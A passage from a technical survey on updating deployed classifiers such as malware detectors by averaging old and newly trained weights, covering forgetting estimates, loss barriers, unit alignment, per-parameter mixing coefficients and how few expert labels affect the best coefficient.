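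**The update is large.** A Taylor expansion is reliable only near its starting point. *Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less* (2026) treats forgetting as quadratic over one or a few training steps, provided the weights stay close enough for the expansion to hold. Over longer distances the curvature changes, even in logistic regression. If an old malware file's score falls from 5 to −5 under the trained weights, its score at α = 0.2 is 3, and its cross-entropy loss has risen by only 0.8% of the full increase. For a file nearer the boundary, whose score falls by the same amount from 0.5 to −9.5, the loss at α = 0.2 has risen by 14% of the full increase, and the detector already misclassifies the file. The quadratic rule describes only the average loss over the old data, not accuracy, which changes when a file crosses the boundary.

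**Old and new labels conflict.** The formula can still hold here, but no choice of weights avoids the cost. Suppose that a single weight matters, that the old data put its best value at 0 and the new data at 2, and that both losses have a curvature of 1. Either optimum leaves a loss of ½ × 2² = 2 on the other data. The midpoint leaves 0.5 on each, a total of 1, and no other value has a lower total. With curvatures a and b and optima a distance δ apart, the smallest possible total is

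½ · ab/(a + b) · δ²

In *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, Störk (2026) calls this remainder the distortion floor. In one simulation of two conflicting tasks, forgetting under plain training rose from 0 when the tasks' features did not overlap to 2.0 when they overlapped fully, and the best merged model had a total loss of exactly half that. In another simulation, plain training raised the old task's loss by 13.94. A method that moved only in directions the old task did not use kept the old task intact, but left the same 13.94 as unlearned loss on the new task.

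Averaging can also sacrifice performance on the old or new data even when some model fits both. Suppose the deployed weights are (0, 0), fitting the old data requires only that the first weight stay at 0, and fitting the new data requires only that the two weights sum to 2. The weights (0, 2) satisfy both conditions. But gradient training on the new data raises both weights equally and ends at (1, 1), so every average has the form (α, α) and none equals (0, 2). Changing the mixing coefficient only moves the model along the line between the deployed and newly trained weights, and better models may lie off that line.

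### Forgetting as interference

In one simple case F has an exact formula that does not require the Hessian. Störk considers a model that computes a weighted sum of fixed features φ(x), uses squared error as its loss and starts from weights that minimise the old loss. Its forgetting after an update Δ is

½ΔᵀΣΔ, where Σ is the average of φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ over the old data

Multiplying this out gives half the average of (Δ·φ(x))², where Δ·φ(x) is the change in an old case's score. So the model forgets to the extent that the update changes its scores on old inputs. In the earlier logistic example, training changed the old case's score by 2.25. Under squared error, that case would contribute ½ × 2.25² = 2.53 to the average. Merging at α = 0.3 cuts the contribution to 0.23, or 9% of the original.

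Störk derives an analogous result for classifiers that use cross-entropy. If training on the old data has converged, forgetting equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predicted probabilities, a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from the other.

Störk compared the formula's predictions with measured forgetting. For linear models, the two agreed to machine precision over 160 random pairs of tasks. They also agreed closely (a correlation of 0.999) when a linear classifier using 300 fixed random features learned to classify 1,797 images of handwritten digits, two digits at a time.

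The formula became less reliable when training also changed the features. In one test on a network with a single hidden layer, the correlation between predicted and measured forgetting still exceeded 0.9999. In another test, which varied the learning rate and depth, it was about 0.93 to 0.95 for a shallow network up to moderate learning rates, but fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 for deeper ones. A high correlation shows only that the two rise together, so the predicted amounts could still be wrong.

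Replacing Σ with the curvature averaged along the whole path, and restoring the gradient term where necessary, brings the correlation back to 1.00. The correlation must be 1.00 because the corrected expression is the Taylor expansion with its exact remainder. This expression is less useful as a forecast, since the operator must already have the trained weights and evaluate the old loss at points between the two models. Störk used 21 such evaluations, which took 1.4% of the compute for training on one task, and found that five were enough in practice.

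The digit experiment also shows a weakness of using one mixing coefficient, α, for all the weights. Each pair of digits relied mainly on about two directions among the 300 features, so changes in most other directions would have done little harm to old performance. Averaging with a single α shrinks harmless changes as much as harmful ones, so it loses some learning that would have caused no forgetting.

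### Averaging weights and averaging scores

Instead of averaging the weights of two models, an operator could run both on every file and average their scores. For a linear classifier on fixed features the two methods are the same, as in the logistic example:

((1 − α)w_old + αw_new)·φ(x) = (1 − α)w_old·φ(x) + αw_new·φ(x)

*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* points out this equivalence for networks in which only the last layer changes. The equivalence gives averaging a second way to preserve old performance, because a model with a large score on an input has more influence on the result. The paper tested this with CLIP, an image classifier pretrained on captioned pictures from the web, and a new last layer trained on the photograph collection ImageNet. On most of the altered test sets, such as sketches, the original model had the wider gap between its top two scores, and the average followed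 it more often when the two models disagreed. The average followed the new layer more often on ordinary ImageNet photographs. A malware detector gets this benefit only if each version is more confident on the files it handles better, which drift can undermine.

The equality applies to scores, not probabilities. Suppose the old model scores a file at −1 and the new one scores it at 3. With α = 0.3, the average score is 0.2, which corresponds to a malware probability of 0.55, so the detector raises an alarm. The two models' probabilities are 0.27 and 0.95, and their weighted average is 0.47, which is too low to raise an alarm.

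In a network with several layers, the output depends on products of weights, so averaging two models' weights no longer gives the average of their outputs. The smallest example has two weights in sequence, v and w, and the score v·w·x. Suppose training moves (v, w) from (1, 1) to (3, 3). The two models' scores, x and 9x, average to 5x, but the averaged weights (2, 2) give 4x. If training moves the weights only to (1.1, 1.1), the scores average to 1.105x and the averaged weights give 1.1025x. Making the change in each weight 20 times smaller makes the discrepancy 400 times smaller.

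Weight averaging suits brief updates because they tend to move the weights only a short distance, over which the network's scores change nearly linearly. If the scores change exactly linearly between θ_old and θ_new, then f(θ_old + αΔ) = f(θ_old) + α∇f·Δ, where f is the score, ∇f is its gradient at the deployed weights θ_old, and Δ = θ_new − θ_old. The right-hand side equals (1 − α)f(θ_old) + αf(θ_new), so averaging the weights gives the same scores as averaging the two models' scores.

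Using requests to a voice assistant, Schumann and colleagues compared averaging two models' weights with taking a weighted average of their output probabilities. Both methods gave similar trade-offs between accuracy and negative flips when the update added more examples of existing categories. Averaging the outputs did slightly better when the update added new categories, but it required running both models on every request.

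### Loss barriers

Between two good deep networks there can be a stretch of weights with very high loss. To detect one, an engineer computes the loss at points on the line and compares it with the losses at the ends. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *FreeMOCA*, define the height of the loss barrier as

B = max over α of [ L(θ_old + αΔ) − ((1 − α)L(θ_old) + αL(θ_new)) ]

The original definition of the barrier, in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), uses error instead of loss and subtracts the mean of the two ends from the highest value on the path. *BUMP* (2026) gives the version for loss and restricts it to models with similar losses. The restriction matters for an update because the deployed and trained weights can have different losses on old data. If that loss climbs steadily from 0.1 at the deployed weights to 0.5 at the trained ones, subtracting the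 mean gives a barrier of 0.2 where none exists. Asadi and colleagues' formula gives zero if the loss climbs in a straight line.

Two models are linearly connected if the barrier between them is close to zero. This property is weaker than the quadratic trade-off. If the barrier on old data is zero, merging causes at most a share α of the full forgetting, and if the barrier on new data is also zero, it achieves at least a share α of the full improvement. At α = 0.5, merging could therefore cause up to half the forgetting for as little as half the improvement. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* notes that an operator could get the same linear trade-off in expected accuracy by picking one of the two models at random for each input, so averaging is worthwhile only when it does better. For CLIP, averaging did at least as well as random picking at every α, on ImageNet and on five altered versions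 of it.

Whether two networks are linearly connected depends largely on whether they share early training. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* tests this by copying a network, training the two copies on the same data in different random orders, and measuring the barrier between the results. *Model Merging* (2026) reports that standard image networks pass this test when they are copied at or after an early point in training. Averaging two networks that started from separate random weights typically produces a network that does no better than guessing.

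A deployed classifier is long past that early point, which is encouraging but not conclusive, because the copying test compares two copies trained on the same data, while an update combines the deployed model with a copy trained further on different data. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) likewise argues that a long shared training history makes large pretrained models promising candidates for averaging but does not guarantee that any two fine-tuned versions can be merged safely.

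Schumann and colleagues trained a language model on 1,000 requests to a voice assistant, then added 500 more requests and trained two new models on all 1,500. One started from the old model's weights and the other from the original pretrained weights. Both reached equally low loss. The model that started from the old weights stayed in the same low-loss region as the old model, and its accuracy stayed high when averaging moved it slightly back toward the old model. The model that started from the pretrained weights ended up three times as far from the old model, with a high loss barrier between them, and its accuracy dropped almost as soon as averaging moved it toward the old model.

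Both models trained on the same data, so this comparison is good evidence that the starting point matters. It is limited evidence about forgetting, because that data included all the old requests as well as the new ones.

The distance between the models, ‖Δ‖, helps explain the result. If the loss's downward curvature along the line between them never exceeds M, the barrier can't exceed M‖Δ‖²/8. Tripling the distance raises this limit ninefold, though there may still be no barrier. Asadi and colleagues use a similar argument to justify averaging after brief training, but it proves less than they suggest, because the forgetting itself, ½ΔᵀHΔ, also grows with the square of the distance. A short move alone therefore doesn't rule out a barrier as large as the forgetting that averaging is supposed to prevent.

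Their measurements on malware classifiers are more informative. The networks classified malicious files by family, starting with 50 families and adding five in each of ten updates. Each update started from the previous merged weights.

| Update | Barrier, Android malware | Barrier, Windows malware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.258 | 0.146 |
| 2 | 0.129 | 0.074 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 0.033 |
| 4 | 0.053 | 0.001 |
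| 5 to 10 | 0.011–0.030 | 0.001–0.019 |

The barriers were small in later updates but highest in the first, which is the update an operator new to merging would face. Each update also added new categories and had hundreds of files per family, unlike a small batch of expert labels. A detector that only separates malware from goodware may face lower barriers, but we can't confirm this from these measurements.

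In practice, the operator can measure the loss along the line between the two sets of weights, separately on old and new test files. For image networks, *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) evaluates accuracy at mixing coefficients 0.1 apart, which takes 11 evaluations including both ends. A narrow peak in the loss could lie between two of these points, but it would do harm only if the operator chose a coefficient inside it.

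### Permutation symmetry and alignment

One cause of barriers is that the order of the units in a hidden layer is arbitrary. For example, a network might have one input x and two hidden units. Each unit multiplies x by an incoming weight, sets the product to zero if it is negative, and multiplies it by an outgoing weight. The score is the sum of the two units' outputs.

| | Unit 1 (incoming, outgoing) | Unit 2 (incoming, outgoing) | Score |
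|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | x |
| Model B | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) | x |
| Average of A and B, α = 0.5 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |

The two models compute the same function and differ only in the order of their units. Averaging their weights produces a model that gives every input a score of zero. If the engineer first swaps the two units of model B, it becomes identical to model A, and averaging changes nothing. A layer of 512 units, the size in the main malware network of Ghiani and colleagues, has 512! possible orders, a number with 1,167 digits.

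Alignment means reordering one network's units to match the other's before averaging. Horioka, Chiba and Uranishi (2026), in *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening*, state the goal as minimising

Σ_l ‖W_l^A − P_l W_l^B P_{l−1}ᵀ‖²

W_l^A and W_l^B are the weights of layer l in the two networks, and P_l is a matrix that reorders the units of that layer. The previous layer's reordering appears too, because moving a unit also moves the connections that leave it. Finding the best orders for all layers together is generally computationally intractable, so a common method, weight matching, handles one layer at a time. It scores how well each unit in one network matches each unit in the other, finds the pairing with the highest total score, and moves to the next layer. Horioka and colleagues point out that a wrong pairing in one layer can lead to wrong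 pairings in the next, and that the result can depend on the order in which the method processes the layers.

*BUMP* describes how Ainsworth and colleagues (2023) aligned independently trained networks by reordering their units, which removed the barrier between them. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) reports that researchers commonly find linear connections between networks that share the early part of their training, and between networks whose units have been aligned.

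A briefly updated classifier is in the former group, so it normally needs no alignment. As Asadi and colleagues explain, training continues from the deployed weights, and each hidden unit in the new model develops from the same unit in the old one. Two units could swap roles only if their weights moved the whole distance between them. Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so 50 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001 move it by about 0.005, which is too little for a swap unless the units started out almost identical.

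But starting from the old weights does not keep every unit's behaviour compatible. Asadi and colleagues checked whether averaging weakened the signals inside the network too much, which happens when units that respond to different things cancel each other out. They measured how much the merged network's internal signals varied from file to file, then divided this by the weighted average for the two networks that were merged. In five of the 20 updates, this ratio was between 0.59 and 0.77, which they classed as a collapse. All five came between the second update and the fifth, and from the sixth onward the ratio stayed above 0.88.

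Longer or more disruptive training gives more reason to align the new network's units with the old ones before averaging. *Continual Learning with Weight Interpolation* (Kozal, Krawczyk and colleagues, 2024) reorders units before averaging even though its networks also continue from the old weights, and it advises against relying on interpolation alone to prevent forgetting. An operator who retrains a network from scratch cannot assume that its units correspond to the old ones. Schumann and colleagues suggest that reordering might bring their retrained model into the old model's low-loss region, but they did not test this.

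## Giving different parameters different mixing weights

A single mixing coefficient shrinks harmless changes as much as harmful ones, so it can cause forgetting that separate coefficients would avoid. In the earlier example, training moved the weights from (0, 0) to (1, 1), although the old data required the first weight to stay at 0. Averaging with α = 0.5 gives (0.5, 0.5), which damages performance on the old data. Keeping the old first weight and the trained second one gives (0, 1), which preserves that performance. Both models fit the new data equally well, because that fit depends only on the sum of the weights, which is 1 in both cases.

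Jain, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaWiSE*, derive the cost of sharing one coefficient. They assume a quadratic loss whose curvature does not link one block of parameters to another. If block p has an ideal coefficient α\*_p, and the loss has curvature c_p along that block's change, the best shared coefficient is the weighted mean γ = Σ c_p α\*_p / Σ c_p. Sharing it raises the loss by

½ Σ_p c_p (α\*_p − γ)²

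Suppose two blocks have ideal coefficients of 0.1 and 0.9, and curvatures of 9 and 1. The best shared value is 0.18, which discards most of the change the second block should have kept and adds 0.288 to the loss. Separate coefficients can avoid this extra loss only if the operator can estimate them well enough.

### Weighting by Fisher information

Schumann and colleagues tried using the Fisher information to decide how far each parameter should move. With α as the share given to the trained weights, their formula is

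θ_merged,i = [ (1 − α)Fᵢθ_old,i + αθ_new,i ] / [ (1 − α)Fᵢ + α ]

Fᵢ is the importance of parameter i for the old data. Parameter i therefore has its own mixing coefficient:

αᵢ = α / (α + (1 − α)Fᵢ)

If every Fᵢ is 1, this is ordinary weight interpolation. A larger Fᵢ keeps the parameter closer to its old value. For example, suppose that training moves two parameters from 2 to 3, and α is 0.3:

| | Importance Fᵢ | Single coefficient | Fisher-weighted αᵢ | Fisher-weighted result |
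|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter 1 | 4 | 2.30 | 0.10 | 2.10 |
| Parameter 2 | 0.25 | 2.30 | 0.63 | 2.63 |

If Fᵢ equals the curvature of the old loss, the single coefficient raises that loss by 0.19 and the Fisher-weighted average raises it by 0.07, even though the average moves the parameters further in total. But multiplying both scores by 10 cuts the two coefficients to 0.01 and 0.15, so the operator has to normalise the scores and then choose α again.

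To estimate Fᵢ, Schumann and colleagues average the squared gradient of the log-probability of the correct label. In logistic regression, each case contributes (y − p)²xᵢ². If no old app requested a certain permission, the weight for that permission has zero importance and the merged model uses its trained value in full, which is sensible because changing that weight cannot affect any old file. But the estimate is sensitive to labelling errors. A malware file that the old model rates at p = 0.99 contributes 0.0001 for each feature it has, while one rated at p = 0.01 contributes 0.98. A single mislabelled file can therefore count as much as 9,801 well-classified ones.

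Schumann and colleagues compared the two kinds of average on three text datasets, each with two types of update, and repeated every experiment ten times. They used all the old data in training. At their target accuracy, Fisher weighting significantly reduced negative flips in only one of the six comparisons, from 1.0% to 0.7% of test cases. In another, it increased them from 1.4% to 2.0%. Over the whole range of α, Fisher weighting gave a slightly better trade-off than a single coefficient on voice-assistant requests, mainly when the update added categories. Calculating the scores took about as long as one pass of training.

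### Comparing old and new importance

Fisher weighting leaves out how much each parameter matters for the new data. Lubana and colleagues include this in the version of their method that averages after every training step. The share given to the old value of parameter i is

Rᵢ = √F_old,i / (√F_old,i + √F_new,i)

where F_old,i and F_new,i are its importance for the old and new data. With scores of 4 and 1, the old value gets a share of 2/3. Multiplying both scores by the same number leaves Rᵢ unchanged, and there is no penalty strength to tune.

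The square root limits the effect of noisy gradients. The new scores are updated during training, and early estimates from small batches can be far too high. If the old score is 1 and the new one jumps to 100, the old value gets a 9% share, compared with 1% without the square root. Lubana and colleagues found that the square root generally reduced forgetting by one to two percentage points.

Averaging at every step tightly limits how far the parameters can move. By the limit derived earlier for a fixed reference, a parameter with Rᵢ = 0.5 and a constant gradient never moves further than a single gradient step would take it. In Lubana and colleagues' tests, each task had its own output layer, and a new output layer could learn freely because it had no importance for the old tasks. A malware detector normally uses the same output layer throughout, so the rule might restrict its learning more.

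Lubana and colleagues also found that three of the four common importance scores they examined, including EWC's, were much lower on average in layers nearer the output. They attribute this to a symmetry in networks whose units replace negative values with zero. Multiplying the weights into such a unit by a positive constant and dividing the weights out of it by the same constant leaves the predictions unchanged, but it changes the gradients in both layers and therefore the importance scores.

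The bias matters because, according to earlier research that Lubana and colleagues cite, forgetting comes mainly from changes in the deeper layers. In a quadratic penalty, the most important parameter limits how strong the penalty can be before training becomes unstable. A parameter with a thousandth of the highest score then gets less than a thousandth of the weight in the average at each step, so the penalty barely restrains it. Fisher-weighted merging could have a similar problem, because a low Fᵢ brings αᵢ close to 1.

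Lubana and colleagues rescaled the scores so that every layer had the same average importance, and the networks forgot less. They also tried two deliberately naive options, giving every parameter the same importance and drawing each score at random between 0 and 1. The table gives average accuracy and average forgetting, in percentage points, after one pass through each task's data.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | Oxford Flowers | Caltech-256 |
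|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 55.3 / 9.1 | 37.9 / 13.4 | 40.1 / 6.2 |
| EWC | 62.5 / 2.1 | 41.3 / 10.6 | 41.9 / 5.6 |
| Uniform importance | 63.9 / 0.2 | 59.5 / 1.2 | 55.1 / 1.9 |
| Random importance | 64.0 / 0.1 | 58.5 / 3.6 | 56.3 / 1.6 |
| Relative importance, from EWC's scores | 63.8 / 0.1 | 60.0 / 1.0 | 56.2 / 1.4 |
| Replay | 68.8 / 0.7 | 68.9 / 3.5 | 64.3 / 2.8 |

On the flower photographs, replacing EWC's scores with a constant raised accuracy by 18 points, and the relative-importance rule added only another half point. EWC may have done badly there partly because each task had only about 43 training steps, which makes good settings hard to find. An operator with 80 labels faces the same difficulty. Replay was the most accurate method on all three datasets, even though it forgot more than the relative-importance rule did. Low forgetting can therefore mean a model has learned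 less from the new data.

### Learning the coefficients from stored examples

An operator with stored examples can skip importance scores and fit the coefficients directly. *AlphaWiSE* fits one coefficient for each tensor, a block of parameters such as one layer's weight matrix. Its network has 182 million parameters in 499 tensors. Jain and colleagues start every coefficient at 0.5, then use gradient descent to reduce the merged model's loss on stored and current examples while the two sets of weights being merged stay fixed.

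Their experiments merge two newly trained models, whereas updating a deployed classifier means merging an old model with a new one. In the main experiment, one model was trained with plain fine-tuning and the other with EWC. The network matches sounds, images and text, and learns new kinds of sound in seven updates. The coefficients were fitted on 840 stored examples plus 120 to 840 from the current update. The table shows the percentage of searches whose top result was correct. Each coefficient is the plainly fine-tuned model's share of the merged weights.

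| Mixing coefficients | Audio to text | Image to audio | Image to text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (EWC model alone) | 29.0 | 40.7 | 20.6 |
| One, fixed at 0.5 | 22.7 | 35.7 | 23.3 |
| One, fixed at 0.2 | 30.9 | 42.1 | 23.0 |
| One, learned | 23.3 | 36.2 | 23.4 |
| 40, one per layer or similar group | 30.8 | 42.0 | 23.1 |
| 499, one per tensor | 30.4 | 42.2 | 23.0 |
| One per parameter | 30.1 | 41.5 | 22.8 |

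The 499 coefficients beat the single learned coefficient by seven points on audio-to-text search, but a single coefficient fixed at 0.2 did about as well. The learned coefficient failed because of a loss barrier between the two models. After the last update, the loss was 0.69 at the EWC model and 1.09 at the other model, but 4.99 at a coefficient of 0.7. Gradient descent started at 0.5 and never left the high-loss region. With separate coefficients, it could get around the barrier, but the model it found was hardly better than the best simple average.

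Jain and colleagues point out that they would not have chosen 0.2 using their fitting loss, and that they would have had to search over the test data to find it. They might also have found it using a separate validation set, scored by search accuracy instead of loss. An operator who wants to choose α carefully needs such a set anyway.

Fitting the coefficients instead of fixing them at 0.5 raised classification accuracy after the final update from 80.1% to 80.5% on CIFAR-100, from 21.0% to 24.0% on city sounds, and from 83.2% to 83.4% on ImageNet-R, a separate collection of drawings, sculptures and other depictions of ImageNet's categories. Jain and colleagues did not compare these results with a tuned single coefficient. In the main experiment, fitting the coefficients took 14% as much computing time as plain fine-tuning, in addition to the time spent training both models.

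They also tested an average that weights each model's parameters by that model's own Fisher information. It got 17% right on audio-to-text search, below both of the models it merged (24% and 29%). On image-to-text search it got 26% right, beating both models on that task. Given these results and those of Schumann and colleagues, Fisher weighting does not reliably improve on a single coefficient.

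### Filtering out directions that old inputs use

Even a separate coefficient for every parameter cannot remove some harmful changes. Suppose that all old files have features proportional to (1, 1), and training changes the two weights by (3, 2). Every old score rises. Positive coefficients can shrink the two weight changes but cannot make their effects on the score cancel out. Subtracting the part of the update that lies along (1, 1) leaves (0.5, −0.5), which changes no old score. This subtraction also removes some learning. The score of a new file with features (1, 0) rises by 0.5 instead of 3, and the score of a new file with features (1, 1) does not change.

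Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Null-Space Filtering for Data-Free Continual Model Merging*, apply this idea without any old examples. They rely on singular value decomposition, which breaks a weight matrix into pairs of input and output directions and gives each pair a strength. Fine-tuning tends to change a layer along the directions that its inputs use, so past changes to the weights give clues about past inputs. Their method merges a new model in four steps:

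1. Subtract the original pretrained weights from the current merged weights, layer by layer.
2. Find the 128 strongest input directions of this accumulated change.
3. Remove those directions from the new model's update.
4. Fit a small correction that restores some of the new learning, using only the weights, and add the result to the merged model.

They tested the method on versions of CLIP that other researchers had fine-tuned separately on up to 20 image datasets. For the smallest version, merging eight models gave an average accuracy of 83.6%, compared with 66.3% for averaging the weights equally and 67.5% for adding the updates with one common scaling factor. With 20 models, the method reached 71.0%, compared with 61.1% and 60.0%. The filter alone reached 80.0% with eight models and 67.0% with 20, so it accounts for most of the gain. The full method took 139 seconds to merge eight models,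 while the scaled sum took 8 seconds.

These gains may not carry over to a detector. The datasets included handwritten digits and satellite images, which probably use fairly different directions inside the network. New malware often shares features with old malware and goodware, and a strict filter would block changes along those shared directions, as in Störk's simulation. The method also retained earlier tasks less well as the number of tasks grew. With 20 models, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by 8.9 points after merging, compared with 7.1 points under equal averaging.

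Kallel, Jamoussi and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Perspective on Catastrophic Forgetting*, also look for old learning in the weights. They decompose each layer's weight matrix into directions, each with a strength, and compare the strengths with the range that the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts for a random matrix. Directions with strengths outside this range, whose boundary the researchers call the spectral edge, probably reflect something the network has learned.

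To test this, they trained networks on four tasks in sequence and then undid the part of each weight change that involved the edge. This lowered the loss on earlier tasks in 16 of 18 comparisons, but it also damaged the task that the network had just learned. Blocking such changes during training worked better, presumably because the network could then learn the new task through other directions. In an image classifier, forgetting fell from 54% to 28% of the improvement originally made on each task, and the network learned new tasks almost as well as before. When they instead protected an equal number of directions inside the random range, forgetting was 51%. Forgetting fell by about a third in a network that controlled a robot arm and by about a tenth in a small language model.

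Kallel and colleagues' method requires no old data, but it involves decomposing every layer and controlling each training step. Their experiments show which directions matter for earlier learning, but they did not compare protecting these directions with averaging the weights using a single coefficient. They also found that a new task's inputs and gradients are concentrated in the edge before training on that task begins. A detector whose new files closely resemble its old ones may therefore have less room to learn outside the edge.

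### Averaging several new models first

Training has some randomness, for example in the order of the examples. Schumann and colleagues reduced its effect by training M new models from the deployed weights with different random seeds, averaging them, and then merging the result with the old model:

θ_merged = (1 − α)θ_old + α · (1/M) Σⱼ θ_new,j

Averaging the models from several runs before interpolating can reduce noise without losing more of what they learned. Suppose each run changes the weights by a shared amount plus an independent random error. With one model, α = 0.5 halves the shared change and cuts the error variance to a quarter. Averaging four models first cuts the variance to a sixteenth and still keeps half of the shared change. A single model would need α = 0.25 to reach the same variance, and would keep only a quarter of the shared change.

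The table gives the measured negative flip rates in per cent. Accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of the accuracy from merging a single new model.

| Dataset and update | One new model | Four new models | Sixteen new models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice assistant, more examples | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Banking queries, more examples | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| News, more examples | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Voice assistant, new categories | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
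| Banking queries, new categories | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| News, new category | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

With four models, the reduction was significant in four of the six comparisons, and most of the benefit had already appeared. Training M models takes M times as long as training one, but the deployed classifier runs no slower. Four short runs on 80 labels would take little time. But the runs all use the same labels, so averaging cannot correct an expert's mistake or an unrepresentative batch. Schumann and colleagues trained every model on both the old and new data, so the gain from a small batch alone remains untested.

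### What a few labels can support

A parameter's importance for old data does not depend on the new labels, so an operator with a large archive can estimate it from thousands of files and store the resulting scores even if the files later have to be deleted. The scores need as much storage as the weights. They become outdated as the model changes, and if the correct labels have changed, they protect answers that are now wrong.

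Importance for new data is much harder to estimate. If 1% of apps request a certain permission, there is a 45% chance that none of 80 randomly chosen apps requests it. If exactly one does, the importance of that permission's weight in a logistic regression depends entirely on that app. If the app is malware, the weight's importance score is 81 times as high when the model gives the app a malware probability of 0.1 as when it gives 0.9. The square root in Lubana and colleagues' rule reduces this to a factor of nine, which is still large.

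Jain and colleagues' results suggest that a small set of examples can be enough to fit one coefficient per tensor. When they cut the stored examples from 840 to 84 but kept the number of training steps the same, audio-to-text accuracy fell only from 30.4% to 30.3%. After the last update, they fitted 499 coefficients to 96 examples. Fitting a separate coefficient for each parameter led to overfitting even with the full set of stored examples. The loss on unseen examples was 4.83, compared with 3.77 for one coefficient per tensor and 4.31 for the EWC model alone.

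But both models in that experiment had already learned from large datasets, so the examples were needed only to guide the choice between them. With 80 expert labels, the trained weights depend on those few cases. Fitting the coefficients to the same cases would favour the trained weights in almost every tensor, because they already fit those labels well. The operator would need to hold back some of the new labels and add old examples to detect forgetting. With so few cases, a single coefficient is the safer starting point. Averaging a few training runs is the easiest addition because it requires no further estimates.

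## How much a few expert labels can teach

When training uses only a few labels, the trained weights differ from the deployed weights partly because the data has changed and partly because of which cases the expert happened to label. Averaging the two sets of weights shrinks both parts of the difference. The best mixing coefficient therefore depends on how large the real change is compared with the random error, and a model with a single weight is enough to show this relationship.

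### The best coefficient for a small sample

Suppose that the best weight for the new data is θ_old + d, so that d is the true shift. Each labelled case, taken alone, would put the weight at its best value plus a random error with variance σ². If training runs until the loss on the n labels is as low as possible, the trained weight is the average of these n values:

θ_new = θ_old + d + ε, where ε has mean 0 and variance σ²/n

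The merged weight misses the best one by αε − (1 − α)d, so its expected squared error is

(1 − α)²d² + α²σ²/n

The first term is the cost of moving too little, and the second is the cost of following random error. Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives −2(1 − α)d² + 2ασ²/n = 0, and so

α\* = d²/(d² + σ²/n)

The table takes d = 1 and σ² = 9. The old weight has an error of 1 in every row.

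| Labels | Best coefficient α\* | Error of trained weight | Error of best merged weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.36 | 1.80 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

With fewer than nine labels, using the trained weight in full is worse than keeping the old one. With 100, averaging the two gains almost nothing over the trained weight. The operator doesn't need to find α\* exactly, because a wrong α adds only (α − α\*)²(d² + σ²/n) to the error. With five labels, any positive α below 0.71 beats the old weight, and with 20, any α between 0.38 and 1 beats the trained one.

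The operator knows neither d nor σ², and the distance that training moved the weight is a poor estimate of d. The expected square of that distance is d² + σ²/n, which is 2.8 with five labels, although the true squared shift is 1. An operator who takes a large movement as a sign of strong drift will therefore choose too high a coefficient, especially when there are few labels.

The best coefficient also depends on the length of training. If training moves the weight only a fraction s of the way to the minimum, the best coefficient is α\*/s. With s = 0.5, that is 0.71 for five labels and 1.38 for 20. Because 1.38 exceeds 1, the operator with 20 labels should accept the trained weight in full or train for longer.

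### Counting the old weights as labels

Bayesian statistics gives the same formula. Suppose that, before seeing the new labels, the operator believes that the best weight is normally distributed around θ_old with variance τ². The precision of an estimate is 1 divided by its variance, and if the random errors are normal too, the best combined estimate weights each value by its precision:

θ_merged = (θ_old/τ² + nθ_new/σ²) / (1/τ² + n/σ²)

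The trained weight's share is α = n/(n + σ²/τ²), which is the earlier formula with τ² in place of d². The old weight counts as σ²/τ² extra labels. With σ² = 9 and τ² = 1, it counts as nine labels, so five new labels get a share of 5/14, or 0.36. If the operator expects shifts half as large, τ² is 0.25, the old weight counts as 36 labels, and the share falls to 0.12.

Old weights can be worth much more than that. In *Revisiting Concept Drift in Windows Malware Detection*, Li, Iyengar and colleagues (2024) held back one cluster of similar malware at a time and treated it as new. With 20 labels from the new data, a small network trained from scratch classified 75.9% of test files correctly, compared with 91.0% for one that started from weights learned on the older malware. The network trained from scratch needed about 200 labels to catch up, so the old weights were worth roughly 180 labels on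 that test. They were used as a starting point for fine-tuning, without any averaging.

The formula does not account for keeping old performance. Suppose θ_old is still the best weight for the old data, and the operator counts errors on that data w times as much as errors on new data. The combined error is then smallest at α\*/(1 + w). If both kinds of error matter equally (w = 1), the coefficients in the table fall by half, to 0.18, 0.34 and 0.46. Even with unlimited labels, the best α would be only 0.5, the midpoint in the earlier example of conflicting optima.

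### How labels mislead

More labels reduce random error, but they don't remove an error that pulls them all the same way. If such a bias has size b and is equally likely to point in either direction, the best coefficient for new data becomes

α = d²/(d² + b² + σ²/n)

With b = 1 and the other values unchanged, it is 0.26 for five labels, 0.41 for 20 and 0.48 for 100, and it never exceeds 0.5.

**Experts make mistakes.** Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón (2026) point out in *FARM* that labels from antivirus vendors and human experts are often unreliable or inconsistent. Which class experts mislabel matters as much as how many mistakes they make. Suppose that 70% of the apps with a certain pattern of features are malware. If experts mislabel 5% of each class, 68% of these apps are labeled malware, so malware is still the more common label. If experts instead miss 30% of malware and never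 mislabel goodware, only 49% are labeled malware, and a detector that fits these labels as well as possible will let all these apps through.

In a small batch, a single wrong label can also dominate training, because a label that contradicts a confident prediction produces a large gradient. A correct label that contradicts an outdated prediction produces just as large a gradient, so training does not separate an expert's mistake from real drift.

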